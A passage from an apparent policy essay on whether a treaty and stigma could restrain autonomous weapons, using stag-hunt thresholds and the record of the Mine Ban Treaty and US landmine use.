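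Suppose such pressure lowers the payoff from arming by 0.5, whether or not the rival arms. In the first stag hunt example, the confidence a government needs that its rival won't arm falls from 67% to 50%, which could be enough to change its decision. Disapproval helps less with the weapons that governments fear most. If the weapons could overwhelm an unprepared army within days, the threshold falls only from 86% to 79%.

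The opposing argument is that the treaty would bind only states that would have held back anyway. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban can count as successful if the states that make or use the weapon don't join. A treaty could even weaken members that face an armed rival outside it, which is why Finland and Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty.

The record on anti-personnel mines is mixed evidence that stigma restrains states outside a treaty. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it almost stopped using these mines after 1991. In November 2024, it agreed to send them to Ukraine. The stigma seems to have restrained the United States while it had little use for the mines, but not once an ally needed them.

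A stigma would probably be harder to create for autonomous weapons than for mines. Anyone can understand a photograph of a person maimed by a mine, but a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as one killed by a drone with an operator, so campaigners would often struggle to show that a violation had happened. An outside treaty could still be useful to countries that do not expect to fight a well-armed neighbour, and it could discourage companies from supplying the weapons. It would be much less useful to a government that refuses limits because it fears Russia, China or the United States.
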